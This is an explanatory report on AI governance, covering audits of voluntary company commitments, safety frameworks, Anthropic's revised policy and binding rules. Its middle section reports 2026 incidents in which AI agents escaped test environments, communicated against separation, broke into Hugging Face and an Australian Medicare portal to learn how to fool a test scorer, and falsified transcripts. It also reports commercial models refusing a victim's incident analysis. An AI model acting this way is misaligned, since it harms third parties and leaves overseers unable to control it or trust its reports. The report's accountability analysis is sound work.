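On 2 October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups in the Swiss lower house called on the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 Geneva summit (Schurter 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*; Swissinfo, *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*). They asked for more resources and an explicit goal of verifiable results (Swissinfo, *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*), which they contrasted with non-binding declarations of intent (Swissinfo, *La Suisse doit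 placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*).

In a November column in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026), Gerhard Andrey, a Green member sponsoring the proposal, writes that the government now recommends accepting it. If parliament agrees, the government will have to decide what would count as a verifiable result. The joint declaration that Rösti described in September would be enough only if it contained a promise that someone could check.

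## Do companies keep and report on their voluntary promises?

Companies have kept some of their voluntary promises and neglected others, and outsiders often cannot tell which. The most detailed audit found public evidence for about half of what 16 companies had promised the White House. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Universities and non-profits have done most of this checking and have had to rely largely on what the companies chose to publish.

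### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- red-team their models
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to run a model
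- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only material that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

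The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least 15 months before.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, either of which would be the lowest. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has zero in their text and full marks in their table. Companies have a fair excuse for low scores, because describing their security in detail could help a thief, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But for each of the three requirements, at least one company met it with public evidence, so the others could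 probably say more.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent. That figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the American AI safety institute test their models. Companies were most reliable when a promise matched their commercial interest, but the audit cannot show that this was the reason.

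Part of the problem was the wording. A promise to "protect children" could mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children off a chatbot. The White House did not specify which it meant or how much would be enough. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting. They recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on it. That advice was still relevant when six technology companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

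### Who has published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments made compliance easier to check, since each signatory had to publish a framework by February 2025. In the latest full count, from December 2025, METR lists 12 companies that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed nothing from six signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failures, though IBM and Samsung could generously be counted as partly complying. It also notes that none of the three Chinese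 signatories had published a framework.

Some of the published frameworks also omit part of what the companies promised. Their central promise in Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the signatories had a published policy that covered both development and deployment.

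### How good the frameworks are

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the 12 frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria on how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

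The AI industry is young and is being compared with one that has decades of accidents behind it. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores may be natural, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion from its competitors. The result was 54 per cent, three times the median. This is the most useful number in the study because reaching it wouldn't require a new safety technique.

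The gap was widest on governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and a company that copied the best answers would score 75. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic gave a detailed description of an executive in charge of risk. Such arrangements are ordinary in banks, so AI companies can't easily blame technical difficulty for lacking them.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. An aviation-style limit would give a probability and a severity, such as (with invented figures) less than one chance in a million per year of an accident that kills more than a hundred people. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also use phrases such as "may consider", which let a company decide in the moment whether to take a step as large as pausing development.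 Outsiders cannot use such a framework to predict what the company will do, or to show afterwards that it did the wrong thing.

For its broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks. The best grade for frameworks was a B-, and five companies got a D or worse. Six companies failed on preparing for existential threats.

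Anthropic again came first overall, with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A. The panel failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by June 2026, but says these still have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. It links the updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The updates are therefore doubtful evidence that companies keep voluntary promises, since the companies may have been preparing to obey the law.

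### What public documents can miss

A score based on public documents can be too low. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, kept its model weights on isolated computers and closely watched everyone with access but published nothing about it, Wang and colleagues would give it no points for security. They acknowledge this limitation. Seven of the eight White House commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a missing document does not prove that a company broke its promise.

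The score can also be too high. A company that publishes an excellent security policy gets the points even if its engineers ignore it. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, and add that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The score can miss conduct that contradicts a commitment, too. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

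The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey, which can reveal some of what documents leave out. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered for the first time in the December 2025 edition. But the answers come from the companies themselves, and the institute cannot inspect their offices or internal records.

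Scores like this don't show what a promise changed, because a company gets the same points for things it already did before signing. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven White House signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. They suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. I think that is a more likely reason for the gap than their having signed earlier.

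These scores are therefore decent evidence of how much companies disclose, but weak evidence of how safely they behave. Low disclosure is still a failing, because the voluntary promises are supposed to build public trust.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

A government-backed scheme could in principle do better than outsiders searching company websites. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers that December. The code recommends 11 actions, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and authenticating content. In February 2025, the OECD launched a framework for organisations to report on how they follow the code.

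Participants in the first round answered 39 questions in seven groups. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the groups as identifying risks; managing risks and keeping information secure; publishing information about AI systems; governance and incidents; marking AI-generated content; safety research; and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

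#### Who has reported

The first round produced 25 reports. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 in April 2025. The participants ranged from OpenAI and Microsoft to a preparatory school in South Korea. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published another 35 reports under the second round. Sixteen organisations from the first round had reported again and nine had not.

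| Developer | First round, 2025 | Second round, by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Probably (one American entry has no name) |
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

The page counts come from Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) and are a weak guide to quality. Anthropic's report was the shortest of the four, but both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rated the company highest.

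Meta and xAI are the most important absentees, since both develop frontier models and signed in Seoul. No Chinese developer has reported either, so the scheme provides no information on DeepSeek or Alibaba. Chinese developers are probably ineligible, because the scheme is open only to organisations from OECD countries, members of a related AI partnership or countries that follow the OECD's AI principles.

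The second round is also a small test of whether organisations keep a promise to report. The OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version of the framework when it launched in May 2026. By late November, only about 20 of them had a published report. Amazon and Mistral were among those that did not. Some reports may just be late, since the OECD accepts them at any time, but it had asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to report by 1 September.

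#### What the reports contain

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which analysed 20 of the first reports, larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society, and developers of very capable models used thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had widely adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Several participants said that preparing their reports had helped their engineers, lawyers and executives work out who was responsible for what.

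That last finding is the closest to an outcome. The participants who reported it have reason to speak well of the exercise, but it is plausible, because a company that has to explain publicly who can stop a release may discover that nobody there knows.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They studied 24 reports and 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described red teaming without giving error rates and often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned. Some of the leading developers had the staff to answer in detail but instead linked to documents they had published elsewhere. Linked pages can change after the report comes out, so readers may not be able to tell what the company originally reported.

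The questions were partly to blame, because many asked whether an organisation did something rather than exactly what it did. The updated version separates model developers from companies that build on or use their models, and adds questions about newer technology such as AI agents. These changes should make reports easier to compare. They were also meant to attract smaller organisations, and many of the newcomers are small firms that do not train frontier models.

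Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honest companies. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits to three serious incidents would look worse than one that hides ten. But without comparisons, customers have little help in choosing between companies, and careful companies get little credit.

#### Who checks the answers

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their own answers are accurate. The OECD checks only whether an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, not whether the answers are true.

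The OECD may remove an organisation from its list if it turns out that the report was false or that the organisation acted differently from what it reported. But under the rules, nobody is responsible for looking for such cases, so a journalist or a former employee would probably have to find them. The OECD also says that a listing neither endorses an organisation nor certifies that it follows the code, so a company that advertises its listing as a safety certificate would be misleading its customers.

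### What the industry-led bodies have delivered

Companies have also set up bodies of their own. Four are particularly relevant, and all have been better at producing documents than at showing that companies have changed their conduct.

| Body | Main output | Evidence about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports, a research fund and an agreement to share information | Members do better in audits, but for reasons that may have nothing to do with the forum |
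| Partnership on AI | Guidance on releasing models safely, and a method for tracking progress | Providers still disclose little about harm |
| AI Alliance | Open-source tools and research | No clear effect on members' safety promises |
| AI Governance Alliance | Papers on governing and using generative AI | No clear effect on members' safety promises |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is the only one of the four initiatives restricted to frontier developers. In October 2023, it announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Its technical reports explain, among other things, how to put a safety framework into practice.

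Wang and colleagues found that the forum's six members scored highest on the White House commitments, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. All six have also published a safety framework, compared with six of the other 14 Seoul signatories. The forum may have helped, since it wrote some of its reports to make compliance easier. But its members are also among the richest and most closely watched companies in the field, and all six were among the first seven to sign the White House commitments, in July 2023. This makes it hard to credit the forum with their scores.

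The information-sharing agreement has the same difficulty. A company fixing a flaw because a competitor warned it would be an outcome, but the agreement alone is not evidence that this happens.

The Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities and civil society groups. In 2023 it published guidance on deploying foundation models safely, and in 2025 it published a method for tracking progress. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a later study that built on this work and examined 13 providers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Companies have been more willing to publish evidence of demand for their products than evidence of harm. The public now knows more than before about how people use these models and how the models might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

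IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI development. The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, also from 2023, brings companies and governments together to discuss policy and published three briefing papers in January 2024. Neither exists mainly to make members keep safety promises, so judging them only on that would be unfair. Still, IBM is one of the eight Seoul signatories without a framework for severe risks, and Meta has not filed a Hiroshima report.

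### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Even a clear promise from a highly rated company may not last. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

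On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would respond more flexibly instead of stopping automatically at a threshold. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company should avoid binding itself in advance.

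Anthropic (2026) says the revision draws on more than two years' experience, keeps what worked and adds transparency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports and a process for external review. If outsiders get good access, these reports could reveal more than the old policy did.

The argument about competitors is also serious. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from a company that takes fewer precautions. The careful company would also lose revenue and influence. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

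Critics see the change as part of a wider retreat. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These four are among the six companies whose frameworks had covered halting both development and deployment. Axios adds that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement.

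Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies which measure their risks against those of competitors could lower standards together, each citing the others as its reason. The competitive pressure that Anthropic cites was also foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. If Anthropic was always going to drop the pledge once competitors caught up, the pledge was weaker than it appeared.

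I think the company's argument is a better case for regulation than a defence of the original promise. Anthropic did at least withdraw the promise openly and explain why. Outsiders could see the change because the old wording was definite, whereas a company that had only promised to "consider" a pause could have dropped the idea without changing its wording.

Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy from April and May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* shows a fourth by November. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for those three but lists none for version 3.0, which changed the policy most.

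It is unclear whether the new policy is compatible with the similar promise Anthropic made in Seoul in 2024. The Seoul commitments give no court or agency the authority to decide, so Anthropic's own interpretation stands unless a law overrides it.

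## How did these arrangements hold up when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from several leading developers broke into other organisations' computer systems during training or tests, although nobody had told them to. The developers largely decided for themselves when to warn the victims and how much outsiders could investigate, so the incidents are a good test of voluntary disclosure.

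The results were uneven. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role in a July attack the same day it discovered the link, but took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government about a break-in at a Medicare statistics portal. No existing network or agreement is known to have carried a warning from one company to another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's August technical report gives most of the dates.

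| Date | Who knew what, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and going online without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were misusing an internal service. The staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw they had used. Tests then resumed |
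| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company again. The two compared evidence, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
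| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of the attack and admitted in it that the company did not know which model the attacker had used. It had informed the police and advised its users to change their access credentials.

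Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but these refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers. An industry network could usefully help developers agree in advance how to verify a company under attack and give it access to their models.

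Before July, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were, even though another team had seen some of them in May.

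OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its software within a day of finding the damage. Software companies have an established routine for reporting such flaws, but AI companies have no equivalent for reporting that their agents have started to ignore restrictions. A warning about the agents in early July would probably have been more useful to Hugging Face than one about JFrog's software.

OpenAI acted quickly once it had made the connection, though it may have had little choice. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI probably could not have hidden its role for long. It then kept adding dated updates to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026). Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such corrections because they preserve a record of what each company knew and when.

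### What METR and Redwood could investigate

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how its agents had behaved. Their analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks impossible to solve as intended, and their goal was to fool the software that scored the test.

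The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

The investigators had good access in some ways. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers. They took no payment and had secured the right to describe the terms of their work.

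OpenAI set the period under review, which excluded the events of May. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The review did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, or the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes. The team could not run the model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems directly. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the report's claims.

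OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts used as evidence, apparently as small experiments. The material was far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

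A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and a law to compel companies to grant it if they refuse. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

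Both views are defensible, since outsiders learned things they could not have found in public documents, but a company that chooses the questions can keep investigators away from its worst mistakes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry should let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In this case, investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but could not run the main model or study how its training had led to the behaviour.

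### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is a harder test of voluntary disclosure because the victim did not know about the break-in. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Ministers later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events, in Australian time.

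| Date | Who knew what, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal, and nobody noticed |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had found and documented the break-in while reviewing past training and tests |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
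| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw, told Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in |
| 24 September | The government made it public |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in. For at least 29 of those days, the company knew what its agent had done. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in by then.

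Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the break-in.

Another nine days then passed before the news reached the government's own AI Safety Institute, which should have been among the first to know. On 19 September a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved the institute, and suggested telling it early the next week because people would ask when it had been informed.

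Some officials also wanted to delay public disclosure. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Governments sometimes have good reasons to ask for this, such as fixing a flaw before attackers hear of it, but the planned request shows that public disclosure can depend on what the victim decides as well as what the company decides.

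#### The hearing in October

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that Altman had declined to attend. Kwon opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting the victims, but had learned that it was better to warn them with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

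In the most important exchange, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email. That counts in the company's favour, since it reported an embarrassing incident it could perhaps have hidden. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was also reviewing tests going back to November 2025, which cost more than $500,000 a day.

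### Other developers and outside testing

Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins during tests. Anthropic announced in July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach may be older.

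Having an outside organisation run a test does not remove this danger. Dubach notes that OpenAI described incidents involving Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Their involvement does not mean that either was at fault, but a joint test relies on two organisations to contain the model, and each may assume the other has checked the settings.

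Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations. This was a sensible precaution, but during such a halt outsiders cannot measure how good a new model is at hacking, so governments and customers have to rely on the developer's own tests.

The work could continue in a safer test environment. Simulated tools, like those the international network used in its tests on fraud, would keep a model away from real systems, although some agents notice the simulation.

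### Did any network carry a warning?

According to the published timelines, companies contacted victims directly. OpenAI called Hugging Face, informed JFrog and emailed Services Australia. Hugging Face's public announcement did the most to connect it with OpenAI, since OpenAI contacted the company the next day.

Two existing arrangements were particularly well placed to help. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had already agreed to share threat information. If Anthropic or Google had noticed its spring break-ins in time and warned the others, OpenAI could have tightened its own tests before July. Hugging Face had joined the second arrangement, Switzerland's red-teaming network, which was meant to give its members early warning.

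There is no known evidence that anyone used either arrangement to send such a warning. Companies could have warned each other privately, and the forum's agreement does not depend on telling the public. But without such evidence, outsiders cannot credit these arrangements with having helped. The forum is also open only to frontier developers, which excludes most potential victims.

### Two readings of the record

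One reading is that voluntary disclosure worked. OpenAI named itself within ten days of the attack on Hugging Face and published a 37-page technical report on its own mistakes five weeks later. Few laws would have produced such a report that quickly. OpenAI also let outsiders examine raw transcripts and told Australia about a break-in that Australia had missed.

On the other reading, disclosure came late and at the companies' discretion. OpenAI discussed another episode, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Without one, each company decides what is serious enough to report.

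The second reading fits the evidence better. OpenAI disclosed fastest when the victim had already gone public, and much more slowly when only OpenAI knew. This pattern comes from a handful of incidents at one company, and novelty explains part of the delay. But the public record probably makes voluntary disclosure look better than it is, because it omits incidents that companies keep secret.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents would solve only part of the problem. A short deadline that ran from the day a company discovered an incident would have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI spent preparing to tell Australia, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that. To shorten that earlier period, companies would have to monitor their agents more closely, and regulators would need a way to check that they did.

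### What governments and companies agreed afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic added that it would already notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected such an incident. On 10 November, Australia's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty to report, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

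The duty is not yet in force. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The relevant one is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government kept the review's findings secret, even though it demands that companies be more open.

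Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Permanent evaluators could notice warning signs like those of May and June, whereas METR and Redwood arrived after the damage was done. The pledges will be most useful if the evaluators can choose their own questions and publish without the company's approval. If a company can restrict what the evaluators examine whenever an incident becomes embarrassing, they will face the same limits as the August investigation.

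The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary. Given the events of the summer, one simple test of it would be whether a signatory reports its next incident before the victim or a journalist does.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in late September that the United States and China would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, he says in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was due to advance when the presidents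 met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

On the eve of that summit, neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a hotline is of little use if nobody answers, as happened during the balloon crisis of 2023.

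The channel would probably not have carried a warning about Hugging Face or Medicare, since neither incident is known to have affected China. If an incident did affect China, Washington could pass on only what it knew. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia's government about an incident. If an American company took that long to tell Washington, Beijing would have to wait at least four weeks too.

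## What have treaties and other binding rules on AI produced?

The binding rules that AI developers face today come from the European Union and a few American states, not from treaties. The first treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's convention, had one ratification in October 2026 and needs five to enter into force. The EU and the American states have moved faster, mostly by requiring practices that companies had adopted voluntarily. Their laws apply to companies that do business in their territory.

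### How governments negotiated the convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Countries outside Europe can join its treaties. The Council made AI a priority in July 2019 and spent the next two years studying whether a treaty was feasible.

Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs the negotiations in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, partly from interviews. The negotiating committee first met in April 2022, but serious talks began only a year later. The European Commission had deliberately slowed the process because the EU was still writing the AI Act and didn't want a treaty that conflicted with it. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

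The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part. Civil society groups and companies such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM could comment on drafts, but governments excluded them from the drafting group and classified its documents. Officials said this was to speed up the work and prevent leaks.

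Civil society groups pushed for stricter rules and won some, including a duty to assess the effects of AI on human rights. The companies mostly lost interest, and their attendance fell after July 2023, when they could see from a full draft that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them.

### What the convention requires

Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), members must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. They must also assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights.

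The convention's most concrete duties concern people harmed by an AI system. If, for example, a city uses AI to rank applicants for public housing and turns a family down, the state would have to make sure the family can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. But the convention sets no deadline for the answer and no minimum for what the city must reveal. Many of its other duties are even looser, with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure".

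Governments also left some of the most sensitive uses of AI out of the convention. It does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticises the national security provision as a blanket exemption.

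According to Hoxtell, the US had argued for covering national security. American officials thought this would keep out countries such as China unless they accepted limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, and the Americans gave way. The common picture of an ambitious EU and a reluctant US is therefore only partly right.

Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception looks more important after the incidents of 2026. A lawyer could argue that it covers a test in which an agent gets into a health insurance portal, since privacy is a human right.

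### The choice on private companies

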